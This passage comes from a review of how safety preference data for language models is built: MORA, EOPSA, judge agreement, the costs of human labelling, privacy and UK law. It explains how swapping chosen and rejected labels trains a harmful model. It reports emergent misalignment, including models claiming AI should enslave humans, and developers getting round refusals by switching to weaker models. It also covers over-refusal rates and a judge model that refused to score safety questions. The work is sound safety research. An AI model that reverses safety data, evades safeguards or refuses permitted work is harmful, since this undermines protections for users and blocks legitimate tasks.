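Huang and colleagues began by testing whether sampling more answers to existing prompts would be enough. On plainly harmful prompts, more than 30% of the model's answers got the lowest score for helpfulness, and this share hardly changed between 16 and 64 samples. Training on the best and worst samples made over 99% of answers harmless, but the model's helpfulness win rate stayed at 53 to 54% however many samples they drew, compared with 68% after training on helpfulness data alone. They conclude that the prompts limited helpfulness, since a request with only a harmful purpose leaves little room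 for a helpful answer.

Their method, MORA, therefore rewrites the prompts:

1. It finds prompts on which the model's answers score badly for helpfulness, such as the diary request.
2. A language model merges each of these with an ordinary request to make several new versions. One might say, "I think my flatmate is upset with me. Should I read her diary to find out why, and how do I start a conversation about it?"
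3. The model in training answers every version several times.
4. MORA keeps a version only if some of its answers are safe and others are unsafe.
5. It measures the gap between the most helpful safe answer and the least helpful unsafe one. The version with the widest gap wins, and those two answers become the chosen and the rejected response.

If the safe answers to the merged prompt score 8 and 5 for helpfulness and the unsafe ones score 6 and 2, MORA pairs the 8 with the 2, for a gap of 6. MORA would discard a version of the prompt that drew only safe answers, however good they were.

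This rule gives a strong contrast, but MORA leaves out the unsafe answer with a score of 6, which is probably the more dangerous one because it gives competent advice on reading the diary. The rejected answer is both unsafe and unhelpful, so the model could lower the loss partly by learning to be more helpful.

In the main test, Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 examples made this way. The starting model gave harmless answers to 46.7% of harmful prompts, and ordinary DPO on mixed datasets raised this to 56.2%, with a helpfulness win rate of 71.1%. MORA reached 96.5% harmless answers and a 79.1% win rate. The best earlier methods reached 94 to 95% harmless answers, but their win rates were only 69 to 70%.

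Some of MORA's advantage may come from its training answers rather than its merged prompts. MORA sampled new answers from the model itself, while the rival methods trained on answers that other researchers had already collected. The harmful test prompts came from AdvBench, which is a fairly easy test because its wording is openly incriminating, and the helpfulness questions were ordinary. Neither set tests how the model treats harmless requests that sound dangerous, where merged prompts ought to help most.

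### Training without a stored rejected response

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, train a model on its own answers without building pairs at all. Their method develops an earlier technique called on-policy self-distillation, which works as follows:

1. The model in training, called the student, starts to answer a harmful request.
2. A copy of the original model, called the teacher, has the same request plus guidance on refusing. It reads the student's answer so far and assigns its own probabilities to the next token.
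3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each point, so the student learns to behave as if it had the guidance.

EOPSA measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P_T(v) ln[P_T(v) / P_S(v)]

The sum covers every possible next token v, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose the student has begun planning how to reach the diary. It assigns a probability of 90% to a word that continues the plan, 5% to "But" and 5% to everything else. The teacher assigns 20%, 75% and 5% to the same three options, so the divergence is about 1.73. If training moves the student to 50%, 45% and 5%, the divergence falls to about 0.20, and the student is nine times as likely to turn away from the plan with "But" at that point.

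This gives much more precise feedback than a DPO pair, which marks a whole answer as good or bad. It also means no one has to collect, label or keep a finished unsafe answer.

One weakness of the earlier technique was that the further the student gets into an unsafe answer, the less often the teacher can bring it to a safe end. EOPSA measures how often the teacher succeeds after student openings of different lengths, and trains only up to the longest length at which the teacher succeeds at least 75% of the time. On one model, this limit started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 by step 50, as the student's openings became safer.

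The other weakness is that the guidance changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence, and 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety. EOPSA therefore trains only on tokens where the teacher shifts away from compliance, starts to consider risks or uses the vocabulary of refusal. A language model lists the relevant words in advance. On the smallest model tested, this left an average of 7.4 tokens per training example, compared with 654 for the earlier technique.

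The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model that reasons in text before answering. The last column is the average score on four tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Training | Safe answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| SFT on safe answers from another model | 92.8% | 13.2% | 72.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 7.4% | 71.9% |
| Earlier self-distillation, all tokens | 94.2% | 4.0% | 73.9% |
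| EOPSA | 98.1% | 6.2% | 74.3% |

The model trained with EOPSA gave the safest answers and kept nearly all of its reasoning ability, but it refused more harmless prompts than the model trained with the earlier technique. Over-refusal rose much more on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, from 1.4% before training to 14.6%. A likely cause is that EOPSA's loss covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't correct unnecessary refusals.

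These experiments don't include DPO, so they can't show that EOPSA is better than training on pairs. Liu, Sun and colleagues also report each model's best checkpoint, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. The method still depends on unsafe text in that the teacher corrects the student's bad openings, but this text can be discarded as soon as the training step is over.

### When an unsafe response still adds something

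Unsafe responses are most clearly useful when the pairs train a reward model. A reward model trained without harmful answers may give one a very inaccurate score, and it can learn from harmful answers written by any model. For a model trained directly on the pairs, the benefit seems to depend on how often that model still gives unsafe answers.

In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used unsafe answers only to address errors that remained after SFT. They had Qwen3 models write their own safety guidelines and answer prompts with those guidelines in view. They then used SFT to train the models on the correct answers, with the guidelines removed. The tuned model answered each prompt several times without the guidelines. If it gave both correct and incorrect answers, one of each became a DPO pair. Prompts that it answered correctly every time produced no pair.

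SFT on 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples provided most of the benefit on its own, raising the average of the safety and non-refusal scores by 14.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 13.3 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. DPO then used only 240 pairs built from the remaining errors. In this design, an incorrect answer to a harmless prompt is an over-refusal, so half of the rejected responses contained nothing dangerous.

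These leftover errors become expensive to find as a model improves. If a model answers a prompt unsafely with probability p, and its n answers are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer of each kind is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Unsafe answers | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
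| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that is safe 1% of the time is as unlikely to produce both a safe and an unsafe answer as one that is safe 99% of the time. Manacá was close to the 1% case before its safety SFT, so four samples per prompt would have yielded very few usable pairs. At the other extreme, a developer whose model complies once in a thousand attempts would need about 1,000 samples to collect one unsafe answer. Taking the answer from a less guarded model requires far less sampling, but the text may be so unlikely under the model in training that lowering its probability further risks the squeezing effect.

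## How much human work remains

Sampling a thousand answers to find an unsafe one takes only computing time. To get the same text from people, a developer has to recruit them, pay them and protect them from what they read. Models have taken over much of this work, but people still define harm, supply the first examples and check the results. The model judges that replace human labellers also make mistakes.

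### What human data costs

Anthropic's 2022 red-team data, which several later projects reused, came from 324 crowdworkers in the United States who tried to make a chat model misbehave in 38,961 conversations. They were paid at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.54 per conversation. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that engineering and computing raised the total cost to at least ten times that amount. A developer who replaces the workers with a model will still have many of these other expenses.

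The conversations were also less varied than one would expect from the number of workers. About 50 people produced 80% of them. Some workers reused a template that asked for insulting terms and changed only the target and the first letter. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so they could earn money faster by repeating themselves. Training similarly rewarded the question generator even when it kept asking about invisibility.

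BeaverTails needed people mainly for labelling. More than 70 workers gave 333,963 safety labels to 99,734 answers, an average of 3.3 per answer, and ranked 361,903 pairs of answers for harmlessness and again for helpfulness. Ji and colleagues paid them an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, compared with a minimum wage of $3.55 in Beijing.

At about $8 an hour and a guessed speed of one label a minute, a human worker would cost 13 cents per label, or about 45 cents for an answer with 3.3 labels. SpecAlign's models wrote and judged a complete preference pair for under 4 cents. Workers would have had to label more than ten times faster to match that price. SpecAlign's figure leaves out the human effort of writing the rules and designing the pipeline, but that effort matters less as the dataset grows.

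### What the work does to people

Avoiding harm to workers is another reason to automate. Ganguli and colleagues warned their workers about the material and let them avoid topics they found upsetting. A smaller group, who reviewed other people's conversations, earned at least $20 an hour, could preview a conversation and skip it, and had a chat channel to contact each other and the researchers.

After batches of work, the reviewers also rated their feelings from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". Some reviewers called the tasks fun.

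The survey is only weak evidence that such work is safe. It was optional and drew 49 responses from 15 people, and anyone badly affected may have stopped working or not replied. Its questions covered tasks the reviewers had just finished, so it couldn't detect lasting effects. The reviewers also had better pay and support than many people who do this work.

Automatic generation reduces how much harmful material people have to write. It does less to reduce how much they have to read, because someone still has to check the results. A checker who reads only suspected failures may see a higher concentration of disturbing text than an ordinary labeller does.

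### Where the work moved

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to BeaverTails in which models did much more of the work. Models wrote 77.6% of its 44,600 prompts, or about 34,600. People wrote safety guidelines and example prompts, and kept 30 examples for each of 19 categories of harm. There were about 60 generated prompts for each of these 570 examples, so one odd example can affect far more of the dataset than one odd prompt from a crowdworker would.

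GPT-4 proposed a safety label for each answer and explained it, and 28 full-time annotators then accepted or changed the label. Checking their work became the main bottleneck. New inspectors needed frequent contact with the researchers, so the inspection team was hard to expand. Ji, Hong and colleagues eventually made GPT-4 the first inspector as well, which gave three rounds of checks:

1. GPT-4 inspects 20% of a batch, and the batch goes back for relabelling if less than 80% of that sample passes.
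2. Human inspectors check 10% and require at least 85% to pass.
3. The researchers check another 5 to 10% and require more than 85% agreement with their own standards.

A batch could pass even if the researchers disagreed with nearly 15% of the labels they read. The new dataset had 265,000 labelled answers and 166,800 ranked pairs, so it was smaller than BeaverTails by some measures. Without a record of the hours worked on each dataset, it is hard to say how much labour GPT-4 saved.

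Some pipelines that seem to need no human work reuse work people did earlier. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, Self-MOA, as fully automated. Self-MOA generates new attack prompts, scores a model's answers with two existing evaluator models and trains the model on the resulting pairs. But it starts from 12,400 prompts taken from earlier datasets, including BeaverTails, whose prompts came partly from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Some of this labour was paid for in 2022, and Self-MOA's costs don't include it.

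The table compares the division of work in several methods.

| Method | Written or judged by models | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Responses, harm labels, most prompts | 16 principles, worked examples, 42,496 prompts, helpfulness labels |
| RLCD | Both responses | Requests, descriptions of good and bad replies, final ratings |
| Safer-Instruct | Instructions, chosen responses, filtering | Harmful posts, categories, a check of 200 pairs |
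| PT-ALIGN | Instructions, both responses | Openings of the rules, fewer than 50 annotations in all |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Most prompts, all responses, draft labels | Categories, guidelines, examples, final labels, inspections |
| Self-MOA | New prompts, responses, scores | Many of the seed prompts, final ratings |
| SpecAlign | Requests, responses, judgments | The written rules |

Much of the remaining human work is deciding what the labels mean. During BeaverTails's first two weeks, researchers and workers disagreed so often about what made an answer harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. Their disagreements included whether a factual error counts as harm and how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers then had workers check each answer against 14 categories of harm before ranking it, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

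A model judge would probably have labelled every answer under the original instructions, and the confusion might have gone unnoticed, but the instructions would still have affected the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), which Menezes and colleagues cite, found that changing the judge's prompt could shift the measured rate of harmful responses by 24.2 percentage points.

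### How well judges agree with people

Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared judges from two companies, which agreed on 95.2% of 250 answers. But one judge marked only 21 answers as unsafe, and the other marked nearly the same number. Two judges assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 85% of the time.

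Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these two judges, κ was 0.67. They disagreed on 12 answers, which is a lot when each had flagged only about 20.

*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o as a judge with 18 bilingual annotators on South Asian languages. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge's assessments of harmful behaviour by a simulated counsellor with those of two experts. The last row of the table gives the agreement among people who reviewed Anthropic's red-team conversations, measured by Fleiss's kappa, a similar measure for more than two raters.

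| Comparison | Items | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Two model judges (*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*) | 250 answers | 0.67 |
| A judge and one person (same paper) | 185 answers | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o and annotators (*IndicSafe*) | 3,000 answers | 0.64 |
| A judge and two experts (*MHSafeEval*) | 100 dialogues | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Three human reviewers (Ganguli and colleagues) | 1,000 conversations | 0.55 |

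These figures are only roughly comparable, because κ depends on how common unsafe answers are in the sample. The 0.86 came from a single annotator, and the sample had extra unsafe answers, which tend to raise κ. The counselling judge agreed with the experts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, which *MHSafeEval* calls strong alignment. That description seems generous, because κ was low, so chance could account for much of the agreement.

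Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model judges and three people rated the severity of harm in 80 samples. For final answers, the average correlation was 0.82 between a judge and a person and 0.78 between two people. The sample is too small to show that judges are better, but on this material they seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

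In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, and the crowdworkers did so 83.8% of the time. The workers normally saw GPT-4's label and explanation before giving their own, so the two sets of labels may share some mistakes. Ji, Hong and colleagues report higher consistency for joint annotation, but this could come partly from people deferring to GPT-4.

Reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six LLM judges on about 350 prompts in six languages. The judges were better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and their verdicts often conflicted. The test had no reference labels, so it measured consistency more directly than accuracy.

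Ordinary annotators may not be able to fill this gap. PKU-SafeRLHF instructed its annotators to set aside questions that needed expert knowledge of finance, physics or programming. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their workers could judge answers about chemistry or weapons. Specialist subjects probably still need paid experts, who cost more than the crowdworkers that models have replaced.

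### Mistakes that a second look can miss

Some of a judge's errors are systematic. Menezes and colleagues list several known biases, including self-enhancement, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. If GPT-4 chooses between its own response and another model's, this bias could cause the wrong response to be labelled as chosen. A developer could reduce the risk by using a judge from a different model family, though that wouldn't remove biases the families share.

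Model judges may also overrate refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), which Menezes and colleagues also cite, found that they rated refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people did. This bias is worse for training than random error because a judge that consistently rewards refusals can train a model to over-refuse.

Using the same judge to filter the data and grade the trained model can hide these errors. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 chosen responses are unsafe and the judge misses 20% of them, always for the same reasons. Filtering leaves 100 unsafe responses, and a second pass by the same judge finds none of them. A second judge with the same miss rate but unrelated errors would find about 80. It would find fewer if both judges were weak on the same topic, such as financial advice. A model trained on the first judge's filtered data may learn to give similar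 unsafe answers, which the same judge will mark as safe.

Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their gains as safety as defined by the evaluators. Self-MOA was 17.1% safer on attack prompts than a baseline trained on PKU-SafeRLHF according to automatic scores, and 7.94% safer according to human raters. The scales differ, so this doesn't prove that the automatic scores exaggerated the gain, but the human ratings at least support its direction.

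### A judge that wouldn't score

Menezes and colleagues found a different failure while testing their Brazilian model on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, with Claude scoring the answers. Claude refused to score answers to two of the benchmark's six safety questions, whatever the answers contained. The prompts alone were apparently sensitive enough to trigger its safeguards.

The software didn't treat this as an error because Claude's API returned a successful reply with "refusal" as the stop reason, leaving no failed request to investigate. The evaluation code excluded the missing scores and averaged the other four. The reports included a safety score but not the fact that a third of the questions had no result.

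The researchers searched their records and found the same problem in all eight earlier reports that used the test. The averages were correct for the questions that had scores, so the researchers changed how they presented the results. Each result now shows how many answers it covers and how often the judge refused.

All six models lost the same two questions, so the comparison between them was still fair in that respect. But it no longer covered the prompts the judge treated as most sensitive, and four questions are too few to separate close scores. The final Manacá model averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a rival averaged 9.75, a gap that one answer could produce.

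The same fault could do more damage in a pipeline that builds preference pairs. If a judge refuses to compare two answers and the software drops the pair, the dataset loses prompts in the areas where it may need them most. Counting refusals by category would reveal the loss, and people could then label the missing pairs. Ji, Hong and colleagues say they kept human quality control partly because models tend to refuse sensitive material.

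### How much an audit can tell

Reading a random sample is the simplest way to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose a developer checks 200 pairs and finds 8 faulty ones, the same result as in Safer-Instruct's quality check. The observed error rate, p, is 4%. The Wilson interval, which Menezes and colleagues use for their own results, gives a range for the true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

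With n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range for the fault rate is 2.0% to 7.7%. For a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the best estimate is therefore about 400 faulty pairs, but the audit is consistent with about 200 to 770. Halving this uncertainty takes roughly four times as much reading. For example, checking 800 pairs and finding 32 faults would narrow the range to about 280 to 560.

This range accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the auditor recognises every fault and never rejects a good pair. If 4% of pairs are faulty, and the auditor catches 80% of those but wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones, the apparent error rate is 6.1%, and nearly half of the rejected pairs are good. A second auditor would help reveal such mistakes if the two work independently.

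A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one category. If self-harm makes up 5% of the dataset, a random sample of 200 pairs will contain only about ten from that category. Even if all ten are sound, the Wilson interval for the category's error rate extends to about 28%. A developer who needs a more precise estimate for self-harm has to sample it separately.

Audits limited to suspected failures have a different weakness, because they can miss harmful answers that the automatic check counted as refusals. For the final Manacá model, Menezes and colleagues read only the 6 answers out of 218 that their automatic check hadn't counted as refusals. One was a real failure, so they estimated the rate of harmful compliance at 0.46%. But the other 212 could include answers that began with a stock refusal and then complied. The true rate could therefore be higher, and reading a random sample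 of those 212 would help show by how much.

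## Misuse, privacy and legal limits

Anyone who obtains a safety preference dataset can read its harmful answers or train a model to imitate them. If the answers came from real posts, the dataset may also expose the people who wrote them. Some kinds of answers are illegal to create or keep.

### Reversing the labels

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns a safety dataset into training data for a harmful model. In the diary example, the refusal becomes the rejected response and the advice on reading the diary becomes the chosen one. The DPO loss changes to

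loss = −ln σ( β (b − a) )

where a and b are still the log-ratios of the refusal and the diary instructions. At the start of training, each update is the exact opposite of the one the correct labels would give. With the earlier values of a = +2, b = −3 and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.974 instead of 0.474, and training lowers it by making the instructions more likely relative to the refusal. A reward model trained on swapped labels would likewise learn to give harmful answers higher scores. Swapping isn't even necessary, because ordinary fine-tuning on the rejected responses would also teach a model to comply.

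Shi and colleagues acknowledge this risk for Safer-Instruct but don't consider it particularly new, since anyone can reverse a dataset of matched texts, such as one for sentiment style transfer, which rewrites a text in a more positive or negative tone. They are right that both kinds of dataset can be reversed, but the consequences depend on what the rejected responses contain. A reversed sentiment dataset might produce a model that writes unpleasant restaurant reviews, which is much less serious than what a reversed safety dataset could produce.

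A better defence is that Safer-Instruct's pairs add little to what was already public. Its rejected responses came from existing posts and average only 79 tokens, so they are unlikely to teach anyone a dangerous skill. People who want a model that refuses less have easier options. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) summarises earlier findings that fine-tuning on small amounts of harmful data, or even harmless data, can weaken refusals. People can also download models with weak safeguards.

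However, the instructions were new, and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 40% of the held-out ones. The instructions may therefore be more useful for attacking existing models than for reversed training.

This defence is weaker for datasets whose rejected responses come from a capable model. If those responses contain accurate, hard-to-find information, the dataset is dangerous however they are labelled. The pairs that Li and colleagues made for Bilibili's chat model pose an intermediate risk, because the rejected responses are the model's own answers from before preference training. If that earlier version is public, the pairs contain little that a user couldn't get by asking it. If only the finished model is public, they may contain answers that it would refuse to give.

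Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed that misuse doesn't require an existing safety dataset either. Their system, *Reverse Constitutional AI*, automatically generates harmful text to test models' safeguards.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

Training a model to produce harmful text can also change how it responds to requests unlike those in the dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on requests unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans.

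Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analysed the effect further in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so the rate for everyday questions could be quite different.

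Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

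Reversed safety data might be especially likely to cause broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. Safety datasets cover many kinds of harm, so a reversed one would resemble the more varied data in that study. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments fine-tuned models on bad outputs and did not reverse preference pairs.

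The way training data presents bad outputs also affects what models learn from them. When researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. *Learning from Negative Examples* found that warnings did not stop models from learning to produce insecure code. Both results can hold because the first experiment measured broad misalignment, while the second measured whether models learned to write insecure code. A warning could therefore limit broad misalignment and still leave a model that writes insecure code.

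None of these results shows that correctly labelled preference pairs cause emergent misalignment. With correct labels, DPO trains a model to favour the safe response over the harmful one. Razin and colleagues found that this training can still weaken refusals by accident. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats a loss of refusals as a separate failure from emergent misalignment.

Some safety methods train a model towards harmful text for part of the process. Ren and Sutherland's remedy for the squeezing effect starts with SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, and Bhardwaj and Poria's loss could reward unsafe replies that were already unlikely. *Two to Tango* also accepts training a separate, deliberately less safe model on harmful data to help recognise unsafe patterns. This seems reasonable if nobody deploys that model or trains another from it.

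It is unclear whether DPO would undo any misalignment caused by earlier SFT on harmful text. In the persona experiments, blocking a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, whereas editing the weights afterwards left the tendency in place. DPO differs from those edits, but the result is a reason to avoid an initial SFT stage on dangerous data.

### Does the rejected response have to be accurate?

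A dataset would be much less dangerous if its harmful answers didn't work. In an example Bai and colleagues use to explain Constitutional AI, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers note that this advice is fabricated. The critique and revision still make sense, because the assistant agreed to help with an invasion of privacy.

A fabricated answer to the diary request might recommend an app that photographs the pages through a closed cover. The answer is useless, but it is still an attempt to comply. Pairing it with a refusal shows a model the same basic choice between refusing and complying as pairing real instructions with a refusal.

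This option is only relevant when the danger comes from information. Hate speech is harmful even when it is fabricated, so this option wouldn't make the hate-speech part of Safer-Instruct any safer to store.

Some indirect evidence suggests that rejected responses needn't be very good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's performance depends mostly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on that of the rejected ones. But this conclusion concerns general response quality, and an inaccurate harmful answer may differ from an accurate one in other ways. For example, if every rejected response contained an implausible app, a model could learn to avoid implausible apps.

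Another option is to keep only the start of each response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They shortened both the chosen and the rejected responses in general preference datasets, then trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on the shortened data. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher.

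| Share of each response kept | Trained on Skywork data | Trained on RLHFlow data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85% | 65.96% |
| 50% | 75.88% | 72.16% |
| 40% | 76.35% | 69.71% |

Keeping half of each response, or slightly less, did not reduce accuracy on Skywork and improved it on RLHFlow. Keeping only a quarter of each Skywork response lowered accuracy to 69.92%, and keeping only a third of each RLHFlow response lowered it to 62.44%. Qi and colleagues also found that DPO models trained on shortened responses performed about as well as or better than those trained on full ones.

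A harmful answer often opens with an agreement to help and gives the details later, so truncating it could remove much of the danger. A developer would have to shorten the refusals too, or the model might learn that longer answers are better.

A model trained on shortened data gets no practice at handling the later part of an answer. Qi and colleagues warn that such training may improve test scores while making the model's alignment shallower. The model might still refuse most harmful requests at the outset, but carry on if it starts complying. EOPSA addresses this weakness by training on progressively longer openings.

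Neither study compared accurate and inaccurate harmful answers. A direct test would pair the same requests and refusals with real harmful details in one dataset and invented details of similar length and style in another. Until someone runs that test, fabricated answers seem a sensible default for DPO on dangerous subjects, because the model mainly has to learn whether to help.

The case for using realistic examples is stronger for reward models, because one trained only on fabricated answers might score a competent harmful answer too highly. Models have also improved, so sampling answers from an unguarded model no longer keeps accurate detail out of a dataset. Such a model might have made up an app in 2022, but a current one could well give advice that works.

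### Personal data in harmful posts

Using text written by real people raises a separate privacy problem. Shi and colleagues warn that their dataset may contain sensitive personal information. The self-harm posts are the most worrying, since many of their writers were probably in distress. The writers probably didn't expect their words to be used as examples of what an assistant should never say. At most 1,895 of the candidates came from Reddit, so more than three-quarters came from Twitter.

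Removing usernames only partly protects the people who wrote the posts, because a search for one distinctive sentence may find the original. If a writer later deletes a post, copies of the dataset will still contain it.

Instruction induction can also copy personal details from the source text. If a post about the diary names the flatmate, the reversed model may include that name in the request it generates. Safer-Instruct sent its generated requests to GPT-4, so any personal details in them would also have reached an outside company.

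Developers can filter out some of this information. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing or redacting sensitive personal data throughout a model's pretraining text and deleting near-duplicates to reduce the risk of memorisation. The same steps could clean a collection of posts, but filters for names and phone numbers can miss a story that friends or colleagues would recognise.

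Rewriting each post, or using only its subject as Maini and colleagues did, would better protect its writer. Rewriting might lose little realism, since models handled original and rewritten 4chan posts similarly. Even fully generated text can reveal personal information, such as the real phone numbers in the DeepMind chatbot's replies.

### Controlling access

Shi and colleagues planned to follow the redistribution rules of X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit, and to require anyone who wanted the data to sign a data-use agreement. Such an agreement records who has the data and gives the publisher grounds to object to misuse, but it can't stop a signatory from copying the file or training on reversed labels. Shi and colleagues describe theirs as encouraging only ethical use, which sounds fairly weak.

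Restricting access to a dataset probably protects privacy more than it prevents label reversal. Harmful training data is available in other public datasets, but a particular person's deleted post may be hard to find elsewhere. Publishers could also release the instructions and chosen responses openly and restrict only the rejected responses. Other researchers could then check the coverage and the refusals, though they would have to apply for access to reproduce the preference training.

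### Permission to generate the text

Model providers can use technical safeguards and terms of use to limit what customers generate. Developers often get around the safeguards by switching models. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) used Llama-3.1-405B to generate refusals. The Llama model refused some of the harmful requests, so the rejected responses came from Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-70B, which has weaker safeguards.

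Developers need to check whether a provider's terms allow them to generate harmful text for safety research and to train another model on the output. Terms vary between providers and can change, and the licence for a downloadable model may have its own conditions. Getting past a model's safeguard, as Bhardwaj and Poria did with ChatGPT, doesn't mean the provider permits the use.

### Material that is illegal even for testing

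A provider's permission doesn't make illegal material lawful. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that creating or possessing such material has been illegal in the UK in all contexts. Most companies have therefore relied on indirect tests of whether their models can produce it. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes similar legal obstacles to testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

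Most of these laws concern images, but some also cover text. The UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act (2026) describes an existing offence of possessing any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. A rejected response containing such advice could fall under this offence even if it were written only to teach a model to refuse.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence would cover testing whether a technology can create prohibited material and investigating whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. Section 112 lists the relevant offences, including the one on written advice. According to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release, the testers could include AI developers and charities such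 as the Internet Watch Foundation.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't authorise anyone by itself. Parliament must first approve the regulations, and the Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. The regulations can allow for conditions and fees, and can make a breach of the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. No regulations appear to have followed by early December 2026, so developers can't yet rely on the defence.

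Even an authorised tester might not be allowed to build preference pairs from the results. The Act refers to activities in the course of testing or in connection with it, but keeping illegal answers as training data serves a different purpose from testing. The regulations, or the conditions on a particular authorisation, may settle whether this is allowed.

EOPSA discards unsafe answers after each training step, but this may still break the law because the model has already produced them. SFT on refusals is safer because it needs no harmful answers. But without a legal defence for testing, a developer can't safely check whether the refusals hold, since that requires trying to provoke the illegal output.
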